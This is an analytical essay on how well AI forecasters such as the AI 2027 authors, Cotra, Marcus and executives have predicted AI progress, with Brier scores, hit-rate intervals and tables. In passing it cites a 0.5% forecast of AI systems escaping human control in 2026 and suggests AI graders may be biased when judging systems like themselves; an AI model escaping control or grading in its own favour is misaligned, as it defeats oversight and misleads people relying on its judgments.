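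The descriptive parts of the story are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace, and were often frank about the doubtful ones. They had written that AI systems would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. They didn't see much of this, but passed the prediction in "spirit". They marked another prediction as correct but easy, because it was already true when they published it. Their story put rivals three to nine months behind the leading company, but they found a gap of two months at most. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that an AI system is "aligned" (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

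By August, the AI Futures Project had clearly missed one prediction. In the story, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a high priority, and the group acknowledged that this had apparently not happened. It said its biggest error among the measured predictions was about public concern over AI, though it also wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey.

We can't judge from this whether the authors are well calibrated, because the story has no probabilities attached. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. The story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. But one of the authors, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, called it roughly his 80th percentile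 for speed. He thought there was about a four in five chance that AI would be slower than the story, so he should have expected a pace below 1.

### Timelines that moved in both directions

The authors' own forecasts for AGI, which they define demandingly as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, do include probabilities. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the year by which each author gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported for both.

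| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

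Changing a forecast is no sign of bad calibration, but changing it predictably is. If forecasters knew that they would soon raise their probability of AGI by 2040, they should raise it today. So on average

$$E[p_{\text{next}}] = p_{\text{now}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of AGI by a fixed year. Between 2018 and 2022 all of Kokotajlo's changes went towards earlier dates, which suggests that he started out too cautious and took years to catch up. A handful of changes by one person, all driven by the same unexpected progress in language models, can't prove this. Since 2022 he has moved in both directions.

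Medians can also make small changes look large. The entries for 2018 and early 2020 are reconstructed from Kokotajlo's probability of human-level AI by 2040. He raised it from 30% to 40%, and this alone moved the implied median by about 20 years.

A median also tends to drift later as time passes without the event. Kokotajlo's median was about five years away in both December 2022 and January 2026, which looks like the constant wait that Alexander suspected in the AI Impacts surveys. But Kokotajlo gave specific reasons for his changes, and his next change shortened the wait.

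That change came in April 2026. The authors moved to the newer version of METR's test, added results for three new AI systems and concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median estimate for when a leading AI company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

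Grading has had some direct influence on these dates. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2060 to 2050 in 2022, after he "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". In August 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding one month earlier to account for the 75% grade. At 75% of the story's pace, something it places 24 months after publication would take 32 months. It would take 34 months at 70% and 27 at 90%.

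Kokotajlo was more struck that month by how closely three methods of predicting automated coding agreed. One used time horizons, another used how much AI speeds up programmers, and the third used company revenue. The methods are less independent than they look, because the same three people guessed the inputs to all of them. A footnote says the authors may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views.

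They also decided in August that their forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they had previously left unclear. The new wording is more precise but harder to score, because nobody can mark the forecast dates right or wrong if governments slow AI down.

### What 33 hits out of 69 can tell a reader

Most commentators who grade their own predictions publish a simple count. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with predictions for the next twelve months, which it grades in the following edition. It has now graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

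That is a hit rate of 48%. If we treat the predictions as independent tries with the same chance of success, the 95% interval is

$$0.478 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.478 \times 0.522}{69}} \approx 0.478 \pm 0.118$$

or roughly 36% to 60%. Eight years of careful record-keeping therefore can't distinguish authors who are right two times in five from authors who are right nearly three times in five.

Shorter records tell us even less. A speaker who is right 70% of the time gets at least eight out of ten with probability

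$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{10-k} \approx 0.38$$

Getting eight out of ten predictions right is only weak evidence that a commentator is a better forecaster rather than a worse one. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance of getting at least eight right, and someone who guesses by tossing a coin will do so about once in 18 attempts. With ten predictions a year, it would take about eight years for the 95% confidence interval around a 70% hit rate to exclude 80%.

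The treatment of partial hits matters as much as luck. The record is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% in a second figure where the report gives them half credit, and would be 67% with full credit. The predictions for 2026 did unusually badly by the strict count, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The rate for that year is 20% with no credit for partial hits, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit. The report tells readers to treat its partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion" and gives a reason for each one so that people can disagree.

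They are stricter about timing than Amodei, who described his late forecast about coding as having come true. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and did not change the grade, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. They also marked as a miss their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, and kept that grade although it came true after the deadline.

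As with Marcus's count, even a precise hit rate would not show how well calibrated the authors are, because they give no probabilities. If partial hits count as misses, assigning 50% to every prediction would have made them almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Assigning 80% to each would have made them badly overconfident, with a score of 0.35.

A hit rate also doesn't show how difficult the predictions were. The commentators say that most of their predictions were about unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". That defence is reasonable but needs numbers. If a well-informed outsider would have given their predictions an average chance of 25%, we would expect about 17 hits, and 33 would be remarkable. At 45%, we would expect 31, and the record would be ordinary. Recording a prediction market's odds on the day of publication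 would show which estimate is closer.

The authors also sorted their results up to July 2026 by topic. Industry predictions did best, with seven of ten correct, compared with two of eight for geopolitics and investment combined. They conclude that they understand AI companies better than governments and dealmakers. This is plausible, but a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time if they were equally good at both, and they chose these topics after seeing the results.

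### Forecasts in pairs

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 give readers more information. For each of five kinds of task, she chose an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance of managing. Someone who is simply enthusiastic about AI will do badly on the hard tasks, while a simple sceptic will do badly on the easy ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports her verdicts as of 13 August.

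| Kind of task | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | Not yet |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text game | Not yet |
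| Mathematics | The hardest Olympiad problem | Done | A publishable paper in a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's score will depend heavily on a few unclear cases. AI had produced many new proofs by August, and she first announced that it had beaten her forecast about the paper. People on X replied that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper itself. She then called the case ambiguous, but still said AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

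Each disputed verdict changes the average Brier score over the ten forecasts by 0.06. If the birthday party and the short film had failed and the paper had counted, she would have scored 0.22, not much better than saying 50% every time. With all three verdicts reversed, she would have scored 0.04. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 0.16.

Cotra delegated much of the grading to two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. On the birthday party, Fable's verdict was that AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it publicly, while Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's verdict. AI graders prevent a commentator's interest in the outcome from biasing the grades only if the commentator doesn't choose between their verdicts. They may also introduce another bias, since they are judging what systems like themselves can do.

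She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This estimate is hard to check because she gave each task a probability for a single date and never said when she expected AI to achieve it. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too.

Her ranges for measurable quantities will be a cleaner test. For example, for the longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026, she gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 hours, and an 80th percentile too long for METR to measure well. If she is well calibrated, about 60% of results should fall between her 20th and 80th percentiles. Her 0.5% chance of AI systems escaping human control for good in 2026 will be a much weaker test. If that doesn't happen, her Brier score for the forecast will be almost zero, but so would the score for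 a forecast of 0.01% or 3%.

Her review of 2025 in Planned Obsolescence is a good example of a public correction because it explains the cause of an error, which she would not have found by only recording the miss. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question on AI revenue, where her forecast of $17 billion was little more than half the result. At first she thought the error came from misreading the question, but she then realised that the misreading had made no difference, because she had got her figure by multiplying the survey's low starting value.

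### Predicting that things will stay the same

Gary Marcus expects much less of current AI than Kokotajlo or Cotra do, and he also grades his own predictions. In *Review of past predictions*, he made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with "high confidence", six with medium and two with low. These groups could have tested his calibration, because a well-calibrated speaker should be right more often about high-confidence predictions than medium-confidence ones. But in his review a year later, he gave a count only for the high-confidence group, with 16 right out of 17.

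Even if all 17 predictions were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 71% to nearly 100%. But they overlap. One is that AI will still be unreliable, another that it will still make up facts, and a third that it will still make reasoning mistakes. Altogether, nine of the 17 are predictions that something will continue, including copyright lawsuits, weak American regulation and OpenAI's habit of announcing products early.

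Predicting the status quo is a respectable approach, and Tetlock's experts forecast less accurately than simple rules partly because they expected too much change. When Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, he was answering people such as Musk, who had loudly predicted that it would. His forecast was therefore informative to anyone who believed Musk, but not to most AI researchers.

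Marcus's medium-confidence predictions were bolder. One was that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose by two thirds between April and October. "Could well be" is vague enough for Marcus to deny that he was wrong, which is one more reason to prefer a numerical probability.

Marcus graded some of his 2024 predictions strictly and others leniently. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big round of funding. He suggested partial credit for his prediction that people would see 2024 as a year of disillusionment with AI. He also counted the wide use of his phrase about AI "hitting a wall" as a success, but this shows only that other people had adopted the idea.

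Marcus predicted that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than his earlier ones because the field had become more open to new ideas. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another sceptic, also grades his own predictions and publishes dated scorecards, most recently *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

### Turning a story into a list of claims

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. The method keeps the story consistent, but makes each year depend on the ones before. If each year had a 70% chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the whole story would have a $0.7^5$, or about 17%, chance of being right. Kokotajlo said in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in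 2026* that he had never been confident that every detail would come true, and that the method had worked better than he expected.

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, was more enthusiastic. "He got it all right", he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and then listed exceptions. For example, the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024 as predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda had not appeared.

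An outside grader had already checked the essay claim by claim in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which marks 19 of 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 as fully correct, nine as partly correct or ambiguous and seven as wrong. The share of fully correct claims fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. A fall is to be expected when predictions for later years build on those for earlier ones, but with so few claims it could also be chance.

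Both "54%" and "all right" are defensible descriptions, though the first sounds much worse. The essay predates ChatGPT, and many of its claims were specific and surprising, so getting half of them exactly right may be a great achievement. Still, readers who heard only Alexander's summary would have overestimated how much to trust the next story.

### Bets

In a bet, two people who want opposite outcomes agree on the wording of a claim. In June 2022 Alexander wrote that he expected AI image generators to overcome their trouble with complicated scenes within "a few months". A commenter called Vitor thought this would take something close to human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of their bet. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available system five descriptions, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, and generate ten pictures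 for each. Alexander would win $100 if at least three descriptions had a picture that was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the blogger Gwern would decide.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, crediting Google's Imagen with three of the five pictures. Imagen did not generate people, so the pictures showed robots instead, and he accepted one as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" because the robot wore a hat. His readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures, and they accepted only one of the five. Alexander withdrew the claim, apologised to Vitor and added the episode to a public page of his mistakes, according to the entry *Edwin Chen* in a third-party index of the blog.

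Surge tested newer systems in January 2024 and gave the best of them two out of five. In Metaculus' *AI image model bet in 2023* (2022), 85 forecasters had given a 90% chance that a system would satisfy Chen in 2023, for a Brier score of 0.81. They may have overestimated AI or Chen's leniency, and the score doesn't show which. In June 2025 ChatGPT got all five descriptions right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

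Alexander won the bet on a much weaker claim than the one that started it. He had originally predicted success within a few months, but the first plausible pass came more than two years later. Vitor was wrong about what the task required, but he was closer than Alexander about the first two years.

Someone who stakes $a$ dollars to win $b$ should think their chance of winning is above $a/(a+b)$. For an even $100 bet, that threshold is 50%, so Alexander could have been 55% or 99% confident. Several bets at different odds would have shown his confidence more precisely.

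Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that runs until the end of 2027. A reader on Astral Codex Ten summarised its hardest tasks as producing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Success at these tasks depends on taste as much as ability, and a judge will have to decide what counts as "Nobel-calibre" years before a Nobel committee does.

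Bets can also expose careless thinking, though sometimes only after the bet is made. Two researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, bet that AI would pass no more than one of a list of milestones by the end of 2025. One of them later wrote, in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that they would very probably lose. He said his timelines had been too long and that, when choosing the milestones, he hadn't noticed that existing trends already pointed to a loss. Having money at stake gave him a reason to write a retrospective, but it did not make him check the trends first.

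### Whether outsiders grade more strictly

The clearest case of a self-grader being too lenient is Alexander, who gave his pictures three out of five when Surge gave the same images one. But he was stricter than another grader when he looked back after the bet had ended, giving pictures by Google's Imagen 3 three out of five, while *Checking in on Scott’s composition image bet with Imagen 3* had given the same system four.

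Outside grades of AI 2027 have also been both higher and lower than the authors' own. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that events were "roughly one month behind" the scenario. The scenario was then less than six months old, so a one-month delay corresponds to about 83% of the scenario's pace, well above the 65% that the authors reported a few months later. The reviewer at Second Thoughts graded it more harshly than the authors did. A reader who asked a chatbot in March 2026 got 70%, according to his comment to the AI Futures Project. People who volunteer to regrade someone else's predictions are often admirers or opponents, so outside grades aren't necessarily neutral.

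Committing to grading rules in advance helps more than having someone else do the grading. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays predicting AGI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It also does not count AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because revenue was still behind the path Aschenbrenner had sketched. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 of that scenario's predictions, asks readers to report verdicts that are too generous or too harsh. Commentators who grade themselves could adopt both practices with almost no effort.

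### Does a good record on capabilities carry over?

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Nardo argued that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have no comparable record on anything else. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but he was wrong about propaganda, AI changing people's political views and the internet splitting into ideological camps. *AI 2027* followed the same pattern with its mistake about China.

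Nardo's explanation is that capabilities follow steady trends, which forecasters can extend if they take a graph seriously even when the result sounds like science fiction. No such graph shows whether the US and China will negotiate over AI or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. She expects such questions to increasingly affect how AI turns out, so the forecasters' old advantage is shrinking.

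The evidence fits politics better than economics. AI 2027's revenue forecast was slightly too low but better than most, including Cotra's for the same year. The State of AI Report did poorly on geopolitics, getting one prediction in four right, but its six policy predictions scored 67% with half credit for partly correct ones, slightly more than its research predictions. These samples are tiny, and Nardo chose the examples on his list to make the point.

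Nardo also complains that forecasts are getting less precise, since *What 2026 Looks Like* described a single future and the AI Futures Project now publishes wide ranges of dates. Wide ranges may be an improvement, because a forecaster can be well calibrated even about subjects they don't understand if they give probabilities close to the base rate. Kokotajlo couldn't do this when the 2021 essay moved from computing power to propaganda, because he was describing only one future.

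His record therefore gives readers a reason to listen to his predictions about time horizons, but very little reason to trust his predictions about what the Chinese government will do.

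## Executives and critics who keep no score, and how they compare

Readers can check the track records of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Marcus fairly easily, because all three published lists of forecasts and graded them. Most executives and critics have no such list. Somebody else has to collect their remarks, interpret them and choose which ones to count, and each of these choices can change the verdict.

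### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled an early collection of AI predictions for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave some idea of when machines would match human thinking. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used these in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* to ask whether experts knew anything that other people didn't.

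They expected the answer to be no, because nobody who predicts human-level AI gets the quick, repeated feedback that weather forecasters get.

Few of the 95 predictions named a clear year, so Armstrong assigned one to each. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer if the prediction was a survey. If a person had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He called some of these choices "somewhat arbitrary" in his blog post *AI timeline predictions*.

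Experts' predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. Predictions most often put AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had put it a similar number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions, and that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They rejected the claim that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

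Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, only one for predictions based on "expert authority", which roughly meant an expert's judgment without further reasons. The comparison relied on this label, which 62 entries carried. Kurzweil, Brooks and three others were therefore counted on both sides, because they had given reasons for some predictions and not for others. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. It had stood for four years, and Grace could find it only because they had published their data.

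The groups differed when Armstrong sorted the predictors by occupation instead. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were for more than 75 years away. These groups are very small, so the percentages are rough.

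Grace's project also removed surveys, duplicates and other doubtful entries, cutting the 95 predictions to 65. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people since 2000 expected about as long a wait as people before 2000, so that part of the original finding held up.

AI Impacts used the cleaned data to compare public statements with seven surveys of similar people. Three surveys gave median dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, three gave dates within the expected range, and one gave a date two years earlier. AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

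Armstrong noted that many people in the early decades of computing said AI was impossible. They don't appear on his graphs because they gave no date to plot. Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s and found that most didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, but the original collection counted his whole survey as one prediction.

Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s. In the cleaned data, the median prediction since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among AI researchers. If the markets are right, the AGI researchers will have been closer despite their bias towards early dates, although they were an unrepresentative group and had almost no feedback.

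### Claims by people with no published record

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss, because the number of American radiologists grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

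Hinton's advice was bad, but the Ledger's test doesn't quite match his forecast, because it counted jobs and he was predicting what the software would be able to do. Hospitals could go on hiring radiologists even if AI read scans better, since radiologists do other work and somebody has to take responsibility for a diagnosis. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

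Elon Musk has been less forthcoming. In 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year. According to jessicata, he added, "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure". The forecast for "next year" is the better one to grade, because "for sure" amounts to 100% and the deadline is 31 December 2026. But according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), Musk has predicted AGI within a year for several years running and moves the date each January. Anyone who does this for long enough will eventually be right, so that success will not be evidence of good judgment.

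Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The Ledger counts this as another miss. The prediction would be hard to prove right or wrong, since "may" commits him to very little and agents at a handful of software companies might count as "the first".

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did much better. In 2025 he said that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge within a year. Todd, who dates the forecast to July 2025, names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after that date. Schmidt also predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which it has not done.

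Marcus badly misjudged Schmidt's mathematics forecast when he called it "pure fantasy". His annual list of predictions would never include that remark, because it was a passing comment on someone else's claim.

Other sceptics have made claims that are harder to grade because they have no deadline. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general reasoning in AI, wrote about the supposed AI bubble in 2025 that "What cannot go on forever eventually stops", which no number of good years for AI companies could disprove. But he has publicly changed his mind on a more important question, when AGI will arrive. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes him saying that he now expected it sooner because researchers had made big progress on what he had seen as the main obstacles.

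A sceptical claim about the present can also mislead people about the future. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models still could not match top human forecasters on questions about politics or society. A year later AI systems held five of the top ten places in a large forecasting contest, and de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thought they were close to human performance. He maintains, plausibly, that his original claim was probably true when he made it. But he clearly acknowledges that he was wrong to suspect that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, though he now also works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

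### Todd's review

Todd's October 2026 review is the best evidence that people who don't track their accuracy can still be more accurate than people who do. He compared the expectations of superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of actual progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were mostly the only group to expect too much, and only slightly.

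The panels' questions covered benchmarks, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the share of work done with AI's help, company revenue and famous mathematics problems. Todd was on one of the panels, so he could include his own numbers. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. The worse miss was probably FrontierMath, where he had expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026.

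He was further off on the Millennium problems. He had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. He calls this "woefully off" and says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

Todd also revisited a March 2025 article in which he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Many readers had accused him of believing AI executives' hype. He had written that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. The article also gave rough numbers for the end of 2026, and he judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He admits that these weren't formal forecasts, so a less sympathetic reader might count them differently.

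Even AI 2027, which many people considered extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he looked at. The AI 2027 team keeps score in public, so his review doesn't simply favour people who keep no score.

### Being late and being wrong

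AI Forecast Ledger has marked four of its five settled claims as misses, including those by Amodei and Altman, who run leading AI companies. This verdict and Todd's can both fit the same facts, though they seem to conflict.

The Ledger scores deadlines. If Amodei says six months and the event takes twelve, he missed. Todd is closer to asking how far off the timing was as a proportion of the wait. If someone expects an event after a time $F$ and it happens after a time $T$, the size of the error can be written as

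$$\text{error} = \left|\log_2\frac{T}{F}\right|$$

A forecast of six months for an event that takes twelve is off by a factor of two, for an error of 1. A forecast of five years for an event that takes one is off by a factor of five, for an error of 2.3. A deadline scorer would count the second forecast as a success if it was worded as "within five years".

The table applies both rules to some claims about AI. In 2024, Aidan McLau, a commentator on jessicata's list, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The researchers in the table are those AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024.

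| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | By deadline | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 10 years | 39 years | Miss | 3.9, too early |
| AI better than radiologists, judged by jobs (Hinton, 2016) | 5 years | More than 9 years | Miss | At least 1.8, too early |
| Millennium problem (McLau, 2024) | About 1 year | About 2 years | Miss | About 2, too early |
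| World-class AI mathematicians (Schmidt, 2025) | 1 year | About 14 months | Narrow miss | 1.2, too early |
| Millennium problem (median researcher, 2024) | About 29 years | 21 months | Not due until 2054 | About 17, too late |
| Nearly full marks on FrontierMath (Todd, 2025) | About 5 years | About 1 year | Not due until 2030 | About 5, too late |

Every forecast that missed its deadline predicted its event too early. The two forecasts that predicted theirs too late have some of the largest proportional errors in the table, but a list of missed deadlines would omit them because their deadlines have not arrived.

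The conflict is even clearer in Todd's rule for executives, which is that things they expect in six months take between six and 18. If this holds, they will miss almost every deadline they set but never be wrong by more than a factor of three. A reader who multiplied all their predicted waits by about 1.7 would be off by at most that factor in either direction, which is excellent for forecasts about AI. Readers can't make a similar correction from a list of misses, because it doesn't show how late each event was.

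Which rule is more useful depends on the decision. A company that stops hiring programmers because it expects AI to write all its code in six months has a serious problem if that takes 18 months. For a government deciding when to prepare for AI that can do original mathematics, an error of 28 years matters far more than one of a few months.

Scoring by proportion also has a serious weakness, because it only works for predictions that eventually come true. If Todd left out the executives' predictions that still haven't, executives would look better than they should. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Even if ChatGPT met that standard in 2022, he was wrong by a factor of more than six. Until then, anyone scoring only events that had happened would have left his prediction out.

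Both rules also leave out the speaker's confidence. McLau's 60% forecast failed and scores 0.36, less than half of Todd's 0.86 on the same kind of event. Probabilities for several dates would be better still. If Amodei had given separate chances for six, 12 and 24 months, a grader could have penalised him for being early without treating him like someone who expected nothing to happen for a decade.

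### How ledgers choose their entries

Most ledgers would contain many failed predictions even if they scored timing perfectly, because of how they select claims. The Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, and people rarely quote executives who predict little change over the next year. The only success it lists so far is a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The bet shows that he thought this more likely than his opponent did, but he may still have thought it unlikely.

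Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* goes further and accepts only failures. It lists one missed prediction each by 29 people since 1950. Someone who makes ten independent predictions and has a 90% chance of being right on each will still miss at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

so about two thirds of these very good forecasters would qualify for the list. Schmidt is on it for his claim about programmers. His success on mathematics can't appear, and in Todd's review the reverse happened.

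Only one of Keenable's twelve entries from the past decade was too pessimistic. In it, Brooks predicted that by 2020 the press would be reporting the end of the deep learning era. The entry rules produce much of this imbalance, so it is weaker evidence that people expect too much of AI than it looks. A claim is eligible only if it has a deadline that has already passed, which excludes sceptics who give no date. An optimist who says "by 2025" can be proved wrong in 2025, but a researcher who said that AI would need until 2054 to solve a Millennium problem won't be eligible for another 28 years.

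Keenable at least marks its less certain entries, says that a miss is no evidence of dishonesty, and notes that some of the claims were company goals. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is less careful. It classifies predictions only as open or falsified, so it has no category for those that come true. It lists as falsified Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 statement that "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years was to beat human-level performance at seeing, hearing, language and general cognition. But a missed goal is not a bad forecast unless the speaker also said how likely success was.

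Intelligibberish looked at some of the boldest claims by executives and found no clean wins, three clear failures, one claim that was technically met and one still pending. It calls such predictions marketing. That may be the motive, but it doesn't tell us how large the errors were. In a later scorecard, Intelligibberish said that executives are typically two to three years early, and that being early "in business terms means wrong". Todd's rule puts the delay at no more than about a year for things executives expected in six months. The two estimates can't both describe the same claims. The scorecard's examples include Tesla's self-driving taxis, which have been late for years, while Todd was mainly interested in what AI systems can do.

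jessicata's list is broader, since she includes sceptics and claims that came true. Of the eleven predictions about 2025 that she graded, one was right, one was partly right, and eight of the nine wrong ones expected too much. The one correct prediction was by Marcus. Her deadlines were short, however, and the same people might have looked much better if she had come back a year later.

### Whether executives are better forecasters

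Todd's finding doesn't show that AI executives would be more accurate than superforecasters on the same questions. The superforecasters gave numerical forecasts for a fixed list of questions, while the executives talked about whatever they liked and Todd decided which of their remarks mattered. If he had started with predictions about jobs instead of capabilities, the executives would probably have done worse. Amodei, for example, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on employment so far.

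Executives also have information that outsiders don't, such as what unreleased systems can do and how much computing power they have ordered. They can even help make their forecasts come true, as OpenAI could by assigning staff to the automated research intern. If these advantages made executives more accurate, that would not be an argument against keeping score, because an executive with the same information and a public record might do better still.

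In the past decade, the heads of car companies were badly wrong about self-driving cars despite inside information from their own engineers and test results. Keenable lists Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan, who promised self-driving cars by the end of the 2010s, and Mark Fields of Ford, who promised cars without pedals by 2021. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving programme, said in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence at 16. Like AI executives, these men all had something to sell, but the technology they were forecasting progressed more slowly than they hoped.

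The most important reason to doubt Todd's ranking is that most of its outcomes depend on the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one test of optimism than to a dozen. AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so people who habitually expect a lot did well. In the 1960s, the same habit led to some of the worst forecasts in the field's history. Herbert Simon, who had made the chess forecast with Newell, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Alexander found that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 were too early about as often as they were too late, so optimism had no clear advantage then either.

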